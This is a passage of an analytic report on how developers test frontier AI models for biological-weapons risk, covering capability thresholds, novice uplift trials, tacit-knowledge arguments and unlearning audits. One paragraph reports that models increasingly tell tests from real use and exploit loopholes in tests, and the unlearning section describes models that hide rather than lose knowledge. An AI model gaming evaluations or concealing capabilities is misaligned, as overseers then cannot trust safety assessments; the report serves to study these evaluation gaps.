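Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because, given the combined results, it could no longer rule out that the model could give significant help, though none of these tests proved that the model was dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat its new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, even though they didn't think the tests were strong evidence that a model could enable amateurs to make a biological weapon. If a developer must show that a model is safe, an ambiguous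 high score is enough to trigger precautions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) still lists the VCT among the tests for CB-1, the lower threshold. But Anthropic now treats each of its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so another high score changes little. The decision about CB-2 is harder, and question sets are poorly suited to it because whoever writes a multiple-choice question must already know the answer, while CB-2 is about producing something new.

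In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. In the model's system card, it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Later judgements relied partly on comparisons. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold, because the model had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying.

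Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, reports that the two models differed only modestly across the tests. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses, which limit how well it can substitute for scarce human experts, so Anthropic treated it as CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 may know every fact in a virology quiz, but it fell below CB-2 because it can't reliably use those facts as an expert would.

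Judging one model by comparing it with another saves work but passes on mistakes. If the judgement on Mythos 5 was wrong, the one on Opus 5 may be wrong for the same reason, and the same goes for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The standard can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, so "below CB-2" may not mean quite the same thing in every system card.

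Other developers use similar thresholds. According to Marshall and colleagues, OpenAI kept its "High" classification for GPT-5.5. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction, although Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind took precautions with both models.

Outsiders often can't check how a test led to a decision. Ho and Berg give the example of a planning trial in the Opus 4 card. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement. That threshold would be impossible to reach if it meant 125% and the scale ended at 100%, but the card didn't say where the scale ended. Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would reveal nothing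 dangerous. Developers also have a commercial reason not to test too hard, since a worrying result means more safeguards and delay. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg found no information on whether four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had tested for biological risk at all.

### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

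Saturated tests are one reason to share this doubt. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's assessment of that model in spring 2026. Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but it reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests. The results could show that it was better but not by how much, so Anthropic had to rely more on judgement. Anthropic had also just revised its safety policy to put less weight on whether a model passes a fixed threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

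Small gains near the top of a scale can matter a great deal for long tasks. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its mistakes are independent.

| Accuracy on a single step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A test of single steps would show a gain of only four points between the last two rows, which an evaluator might attribute to noise or a few badly written questions, although the model's failure rate on the whole task would fall from 40% to 10%. In real tasks, a mistake is less likely to cause failure, because a model or a person can often notice it and try again. But two models that differ modestly on short questions could still differ considerably in what they can accomplish.

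Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Testing before release could therefore miss a dangerous ability, even if the questions were hard enough to reveal it.

Open-ended work with specialists is the most promising way to catch a jump in ability, because experts can follow up on abilities that nobody thought to write a question about, but it is slow to repeat for every model. The review of Mythos 5.1 points out how much Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends on such human-run tests. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026, when Anthropic introduced a sequence-design task with Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all came out in the next three months or slightly more.

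## From test scores to what people can do with a model

Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would not measure what a person can do with the model. A beginner has to notice a problem and describe it, the model has to give correct advice, and the beginner has to believe the advice, understand it and carry it out herself. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Researchers use **uplift** to mean the difference in performance between people who can use a model and similar people who can't. Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift for novices in biology, with seemingly contradictory results. In one, models made no clear difference to how many novices finished a series of laboratory tasks. In the other, novices worked at a computer, and models greatly improved their answers to biology questions.

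### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were from biology-related fields.

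Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks resembled parts of building a virus but used low-risk materials. For each task, participants got a goal but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

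Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of participants who succeeded at each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

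The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference was not statistically significant, nor were any of the differences in the table.

Some results suggested that the models helped. The group with models succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this task with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models probably helped a little, but they may have had no effect or even slightly reduced success.

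People with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at all but the last step of assembling DNA. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at later steps. But when Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

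### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. If two more people with models had done so, that group would have been ahead by six to five. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

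A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Active Site planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people finished that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. A trial like this would therefore miss a real doubling about two times in three. The null result is weak evidence against a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one.

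The results still surprised people. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict them. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of novices would finish without models and 27% with them. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do on their own and how much the models would help.

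The trial was easier than a real project in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. But it was also harder in that participants had only eight weeks to learn all this alone.

The participants may not have made good use of the models either. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that such a trial measures a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the trial, but 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, even though a picture can help a model work out what has gone wrong. More practised users might have gained more, but this is uncertain, because people who used the models heavily or uploaded many pictures were not clearly better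 at keeping cells alive than people who didn't.

### Larger gains at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Some were question sets, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and others involved programming or long design problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds switched between working with models and with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

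With models, the novices' odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, so Zhang and colleagues somewhat overstate the gain when they describe the novices as 4.16 times as accurate. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, including the VCT, where novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without.

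But the models often did better on their own.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the first two tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. Instead, 83% of participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Checking is usually a good habit, but a novice who can't tell good advice from bad may reject the good advice too.

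The result on Humanity's Last Exam was the opposite, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. But the result may also reflect that a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Novices did no better with models on one set of problems, a long virology exercise. They scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without them. The researchers had given participants the most important scientific paper along with the exercise, so a model had less to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

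Chance in the laboratory trial is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two studies. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the people using them would have finished, which is 17 people instead of the actual four. Even a small trial would probably have detected an effect that large.

A better explanation is that the novices had to do different things in the two studies. At a computer, the answer is the finished product, so the novice only has to pass on what the model produces, whereas in a laboratory the model can only give advice. Novices in the laboratory study also had to succeed at three separate tasks to reach the measured outcome, while those in the computer study got credit for each problem.

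The computer problems also came with the important details already picked out, whereas participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a related concern about tests that use charts and images from scientific papers. Those images were chosen for publication, so they may be much clearer than what a scientist sees on an ordinary day.

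Finally, some participants in the computer study had experience evaluating or prompting language models, which probably made them better than most novices at getting help from one. Although their gains were large, they still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

Working scientists seem to notice the same divide. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

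### Wrong advice from models with high scores

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organization RAND reported that some of the novices' difficulties in the laboratory trial began before the hands-on work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the people who had used models. A lack of manual skill may therefore be only part of the explanation for the trial's result, even if the models knew enough.

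Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at the task of assembling DNA, which begins with choosing materials and a method. A person can do this step entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials as choosing correctly because their orders included the right materials, but many of them had ordered wrong ones too. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt.

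| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordered materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So only 29 people had any chance of succeeding at the manual part, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original count gives 12 out of 56, or 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the true rate could be as high as 41%. They are right to be cautious, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might have done worse even with the right materials. And 17 of the 29 still failed, so manual skill mattered too.

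The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. This helps explain why the people who used them did only about as well on this task as the group that used the internet.

Active Site had chosen these models partly for their scores on tests such as ProtocolQA and the VCT. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Yet the models often failed to help with a choice that required no manual skill. Like the clinical models that accepted a rule and then failed to apply it, they could do well on questions about laboratory work and still get a particular case wrong. They also handled poorly written prompts much less well than newer models, and novices often write such prompts. A high score on questions written by experts can therefore overestimate how much a model will help a beginner, even before the beginner starts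 any hands-on work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the important mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely, but better answers to old questions don't show that more people would finish the work, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the full trial with newer models.

Results about language models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened, including the reversal curse and the difficulty with two-hop questions. Most of the expired findings were mistakes that newer models have stopped making, and the bad advice about materials looks like a mistake of this type. The novice's part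 in the result will probably change more slowly, because a better model can make up for her badly worded questions but not for her unsteady hands.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is more often a lack of hands-on skill than a lack of knowledge. If so, a model could answer every factual question about biology correctly and still be of little use to novices.

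SecureBio disagrees. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for several very different things. Some tacit knowledge is judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, and some belongs to a team whose members rely on each other. They think it is more useful, when assessing risk, to ask how long each skill takes to learn and whether a person would need it at all. The table gives their estimates, with examples from baking added.

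| Skill | Time to learn | A similar skill in baking |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Shaping a loaf |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Following a two-day recipe |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months | Seeing that dough has risen for too long |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Adjusting a recipe for a different flour and oven |
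| Diagnosing new failures | Years | Finding a fault that no cookbook describes |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but they object that talk of a single "tacit knowledge barrier" makes the skills at the top seem just as hard. They argue that basic laboratory skills are well documented and that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes. They also point out that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

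These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone working alone with a model. The argument also depends on the claim that the simplest route to serious harm requires only basic skills. That claim is hard to debate in public because the evidence for or against it would be hazardous. People on the other side have the same problem when they appeal to the "tricks of the trade" that obscure procedures supposedly require.

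The laboratory trial provides evidence for both sides. Active Site had expected keeping cells alive to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of novices managed it with only the internet, which supports Jia and colleagues. On the other hand, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded at assembling DNA or producing a virus, although some of the DNA failures came from choosing the wrong materials.

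Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys some skills better than text does, which would limit how much a chatbot can help. But it also means that much supposedly tacit knowledge is available to anyone who can watch a video. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

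Skills towards the bottom of the table call for judgement, some of which a model might be able to supply. For *LabBench* (a different test from LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents everything known at the time and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice often couldn't supply such a hint. The criteria were based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent with a different but sensible plan could lose marks.

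It therefore makes more sense to think of several barriers than of one. Inexperience offers little protection where a few weeks of practice are enough, but much more where someone has to work out why an experiment failed and no written source gives the answer. In those cases, the models of late 2026 don't yet reliably make up for a lack of experience.

### A small trial that states its own limits

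Trials like Active Site's are too slow for most decisions about releasing a model. Four new frontier models came out while that trial was running. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model.

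A developer can also run a much smaller trial before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one by Reflection, the company that makes Beam. Twenty people from non-scientific backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, using only the model they were assigned. Ten used Beam and ten used a competing model, Kimi K3. A specialist then marked the plans against 14 criteria.

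Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, covered a single scenario and found no statistically significant difference. It also says that a written plan can't capture tacit knowledge or show whether the plan would work, and it treats the result as one piece of evidence among several.

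Even so, Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, which goes a little too far. Nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either added. The conclusion is still reasonable for the typical participant, because someone who scores zero with a model can't have gained anything on that scale. It is much less safe for the person who scored 56, who might have done equally well with a search engine or might have failed without the model. For misuse, a rare success may matter more than the typical result, and a trial with ten people per group provides very little evidence about rare successes.

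In the same report, Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the highest of the 13 models compared and about twice the reference score for human experts. Almost none of that knowledge made it into the novices' plans. Refusals may be part of the reason, since Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests on BioTIER, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Some of the zeros may also reflect bad advice, or novices who didn't know what to ask, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

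The distinction matters especially for Beam because Reflection publishes the model's weights. According to the METR post, a company could release a model first and run a thorough trial later, as long as it can tighten the safeguards if the trial finds a problem. Reflection can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded. It says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

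## Whether unlearning audits find the knowledge that remains

A company that publishes a model's weights, as Reflection does with Beam, can first try to remove dangerous knowledge. Removing chosen knowledge from a trained model is called **unlearning**, and an audit should show whether it worked. Auditors usually ask direct questions about the knowledge and count wrong answers as success, even though a model can answer wrongly about a fact it still has.

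### What unlearning changes

The surest way to remove knowledge is to delete every document that contains it and train a new model on the rest. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) call this exact unlearning in *Breaking Chains* and point out that it is impractical for large models. Researchers have therefore developed faster, approximate methods that adjust a model after it has been trained. These methods use a forget set, which contains examples of the knowledge to remove, and often a retain set of knowledge to protect. Four of these methods come up repeatedly in the studies below.

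| Method | How it changes the model |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Runs training in reverse, so that the text in the forget set becomes less likely |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Also makes that text less likely, but keeps the model closer to the original |
| Task vector | Trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights |
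| RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP | Disturbs the model's internal representations of text in the forget set and keeps those of harmless text nearly the same |

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, measure the result as **forget quality**:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20% has a forget quality of 75%. A score of zero means that accuracy didn't change, and a negative score means that it improved. On a four-option test like WMDP, a model that had forgotten everything would still guess about a quarter of the answers correctly, so a fall from 80% to 25% gives a forget quality of only 69%.

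If a developer tries to remove the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, and the model then answers a question about it wrongly, the fall in accuracy can mean several things.

- The fact may be **gone**. Nothing in the weights links the band's first gig to the club.
- The fact may be there but **not produced**. The weights still hold the link, but the model refuses to answer or names another club.
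- The fact may be **deducible**. The link is gone, but the model still knows the date of the first gig and who played at the Boardwalk that night.

A direct question can't show whether a model has lost knowledge or is hiding it. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, points out that checking only whether the answer has disappeared can reward a model for making something up or for refusing to state what it still knows. *Erase or Hide?* distinguishes methods that erase knowledge from those that hide it by adding an opposing influence inside the network.

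### Testing what depends on the fact

If unlearning removes a model's knowledge of who runs Tesla, the model should no longer be able to answer where Tesla's chief executive was born. Choi and colleagues built a test of this idea from MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions about real people, companies and places. They applied unlearning to 523 single facts in two small models, then asked the models multi-hop questions that depended on those facts.

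With NPO and some extra training on a retain set, the share of single facts that the researchers could still extract from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 99.2% to 66.8%. The score on the multi-hop questions fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. Most of these questions depended on one of the targeted facts, so losing a third of those facts should have lowered this score by about a third too. Not all of the eight-point drop was due to forgetting, since the score on unrelated multi-hop questions also fell by three points.

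The lenient measure makes the result look more dramatic than it is. When the model wrote its own answers to the multi-hop questions, they overlapped with the correct ones by only 29%, both before and after unlearning. The model may also have used shortcuts, for instance if it had often seen Tesla and Pretoria mentioned together. A correct multi-hop answer shows that someone can still get the final answer out of the model, but it doesn't prove that the targeted fact has survived.

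Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, approached the problem from the other end. They asked which facts a model must lose before nobody can work out the target fact from what remains. Let *K* be the facts the model knew, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of logical rules. Everything that follows from the remaining facts is written Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*). The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

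k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

In their example, the target fact is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and a rule allows the target to be deduced from these two facts. Deep unlearning therefore requires removing the target and at least one of the other two. A set of facts is minimal if removing all of them is enough for deep unlearning and removing only some of them is not. Recall is the share of a minimal set that a method removed, calculated for whichever minimal set gives the highest share. This measure is unrelated to a model recalling a fact. In the example, a method that removes only the target has a recall of one half. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the minimal set that the model keeps.

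Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They taught the facts to four models, then tried to remove 55 target facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little other damage. But no method reached 80% on both recall and accuracy (the share of other facts kept) on any model. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 80%. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten, and related facts were damaged most. Gradient ascent preserved over 80% of the biographical facts in the two larger models but only about 60% of the family relationships.

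Even 80% recall would usually not be enough, because the target can generally still be deduced until a whole minimal set has been removed. However, the measure establishes only that the target follows from what the model still knows, not that the model would deduce it. This is a reasonable standard for hazardous knowledge, because a model that can write out its steps is good at combining facts it recalls, and a person could also combine them.

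Real knowledge is harder to map than facts about an invented family. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out that a model holds facts with different degrees of certainty, so an auditor can't simply list what it knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains that the developer has to reason backwards from the target to work out which supporting facts to remove.

*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether unlearning removes the knowledge it should and keeps the rest. The researchers started with 664 questions about 200 famous people and added 1,992 rewordings, 1,714 multi-hop questions and 4,671 questions about other people or things that happen to have the same answer. All the questions were multiple choice with three options, and the researchers stopped each unlearning method once accuracy on the forget set had fallen to chance.

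Rewording the questions did little to bring the knowledge back. After gradient ascent with a retain set, the small model Gemma 2 2B fell from 82% to 34% on the reworded questions. But its score on other questions with the same answer also fell, from 80% to 67%. For example, after the model unlearned that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, the probability it gave to Los Angeles as the singer Jamie Grace's birthplace fell from 56% to 26%. The model seems to have learned partly to avoid an answer, instead of forgetting a fact about one person.

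The multi-hop score in FaithUn is the average of the error rate on questions that depend on an unlearned fact and the accuracy on the other multi-hop questions. A model that does equally well on both kinds scores 50, however much it knows. Gemma 2 2B scored 48.7 before unlearning and between 48 and 53 after six standard methods. If it had started at 80% accuracy on both kinds and fallen to chance only on the dependent questions, it would have ended at about 73. After the standard methods, then, the model still did about as well on the questions it should fail as on those it should still answer. However, some of the dependent questions were easy to guess. After unlearning Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship, the model was as confident as before that her country uses the dollar, but it might have guessed this from her English name and the three options.

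*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) includes reversed questions among the 1,614 it uses to test whether a model has forgotten a fact, though the unlearning itself used only direct questions. It scores answers by how much of the right answer's text they contain, so forget quality here is based on text overlap instead of accuracy. For NPO on Llama 3 8B, forget quality was 61% on direct questions, 33% on multi-hop questions and only 13% on reversed questions. On Mistral 7B, NPO removed nearly everything that the direct and multi-hop questions could detect, but forget quality on the reversed questions was only 58%. This fits the evidence that models store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, so an audit that tests only one direction can miss an intact entry for the other.

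GONE also tested in-context unlearning, which instructs the model in the prompt to act as if it had forgotten something and leaves the weights unchanged. By Dahal and colleagues' measure, the method's unlearning score on Llama was 100% for direct questions and 95% for multi-hop ones. But the model refused to answer 71.5% of the time and did badly on facts it should have kept. Although indirect questions can reveal remaining knowledge, a model's failure to answer them doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

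### Six routes to the same knowledge

Most indirect tests use chains, in which one fact leads to the next. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues published a benchmark with six logical structures, using facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books. They tested six unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B. GPT-4o wrote the questions without mentioning the fact the model was supposed to forget, and other models removed questions that were ambiguous or didn't require the intended steps. Human reviewers and three further models rated samples of the questions highly.

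The table shows the forget quality of two methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The examples follow the benchmark's, except the one about another name, which is an added illustration.

| Structure | Example | Task vector | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Of which country was Louis Joseph a citizen? | 59.0% | 22.0% |
| Chain of facts | On which continent was that country? (without naming France) | 63.5% | 33.0% |
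| General rule applied to a case | What must Harry Potter do as a Quidditch Seeker? | 52.7% | 6.8% |
| Another name for the same thing | Which school did the Boy Who Lived attend? | 39.8% | 81.6% |
| Shared property | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (both are owls) | 69.4% | 87.9% |
| Elimination | If the Minister for Magic is not Scrimgeour, who is it? | 34.9% | 81.3% |
| Reasoning back from a consequence | All Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic, and X does not. What follows? | 27.6% | 10.6% |

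An auditor who asked only direct questions would think the task vector had removed more than half of the knowledge, although the model kept most of its performance when it had to reason back from a consequence. With RMU, the same auditor would see little forgetting and miss a near-total loss of performance on questions about shared properties.

Three models, six methods and six structures of indirect question give 108 comparisons between a direct score and an indirect one. Forget quality was lower on the indirect questions in 62 comparisons, higher in 45 and the same in one. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and method, at least one structure scored lower than the direct questions, and in 15 at least one scored higher. Qian and colleagues emphasize the structures that resist unlearning most, but with six to choose from, chance alone will often produce a low score.

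The question structure on which the task vector's results look most worrying may not measure knowledge. The question about Dumbledore's students states the rule and the exception, so a model could answer it by logic without having been trained on the books. If many questions with this structure are similar, low forget quality on them only shows that the model can still reason.

Some of the scores also can't reflect forgetting. After a method called attention shifting, Llama's forget quality was −54.8% on questions that apply a general rule, which means it answered about 55% more of them correctly than before. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 65%. The method evidently changed how the model answers these questions, apart from any change in what it knows.

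High forget scores can also come from general damage to the model. In the MQuAKE experiments on Llama, a method called PALU had the best overall forget quality, 93.0%, but the model kept only half of its general reasoning ability. RMU preserved 99.2% of that ability but removed much less of the targeted knowledge. Qian and colleagues don't say which dataset the scores for the separate structures come from, so readers can't check how much of those scores damage explains.

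Three of these studies used NPO and reported scores that allow a rough comparison. The studies used different questions and measures, so only the two figures within each row are directly comparable.

| Study | Model | Forget quality, direct | Forget quality, multi-hop chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 8% |
| Dahal and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 61% | 33% |
| Dahal and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 99% | Over 99% |
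| Qian and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 61% |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen3 14B | 28% | 25% |
| Qian and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | 59% | 66% |

Direct questions underestimated what the models still knew more often than they overestimated it, sometimes by a lot. The size of the error varies too much between models for an auditor to correct a direct score by a standard amount.

### Does this carry over to hazardous knowledge?

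All these tests use general facts, invented people or fiction. Yang et al. and Qian et al. both compare their benchmarks with earlier ones and list WMDP as having no multi-hop questions. Neither comparison includes an indirect test on WMDP's subjects. Any conclusion about hazardous knowledge therefore relies on analogy.

There are reasons to expect less leakage when the target is dangerous technical knowledge. The facts in these studies are mostly about famous people and places, which a model has seen in many contexts and can therefore recover in many ways. Specialist technical facts are rarer in training text, and models recall rare facts less well. Developers also usually want to remove a whole subject. The methods in Wu and colleagues' experiment targeted one fact at a time, which left the supporting facts in place. A method that targets a whole subject may remove those facts too.

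A developer who removes hazardous biology from a model wants to keep ordinary biology, and the two overlap. Some of the knowledge the developer keeps may support conclusions the developer meant to remove. How often this happens has to be tested directly, because it can't be inferred from results about Tom Cruise's citizenship.

People can often restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove, so a model that answers a question wrong after unlearning may later answer it correctly.

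### Harmless knowledge lost nearby

Unlearning can also remove too much. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested models produced by four unlearning methods, including the version of Zephyr 7B from which Li and colleagues had removed hazardous biology knowledge with RMU.

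RMU appeared to do almost no harm on standard tests. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.4%. Ko and colleagues then had a language model write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. They removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could help answer, which left 105. Another model graded the responses from 1 to 10. Unlearning lowered the average grade from 7.8 to 4.5, and 45.7% of the unlearned model's responses got the lowest grade, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. The model couldn't give a coherent answer even when asked how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

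The researchers also trained a second model to search for questions that would make the unlearned model fail. On the 75 questions they kept from this search, 98.7% of the responses got the lowest grade. This figure doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose these questions for the failures they produced. It does show that the failures exist and that a fixed test like MMLU can miss them. The 45.7% figure is more informative, though it applies only to questions built around keywords from the forget set.

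Such damage also makes a successful audit harder to interpret. If a model answers harmless virology questions with gibberish, a wrong answer to a hazardous one may show only that it can no longer answer questions on the subject. The auditor might conclude that the method had removed only the dangerous knowledge, when it had made the model bad at a whole area of biology. That may be acceptable to someone worried only about misuse, but not to a medical student using the model.

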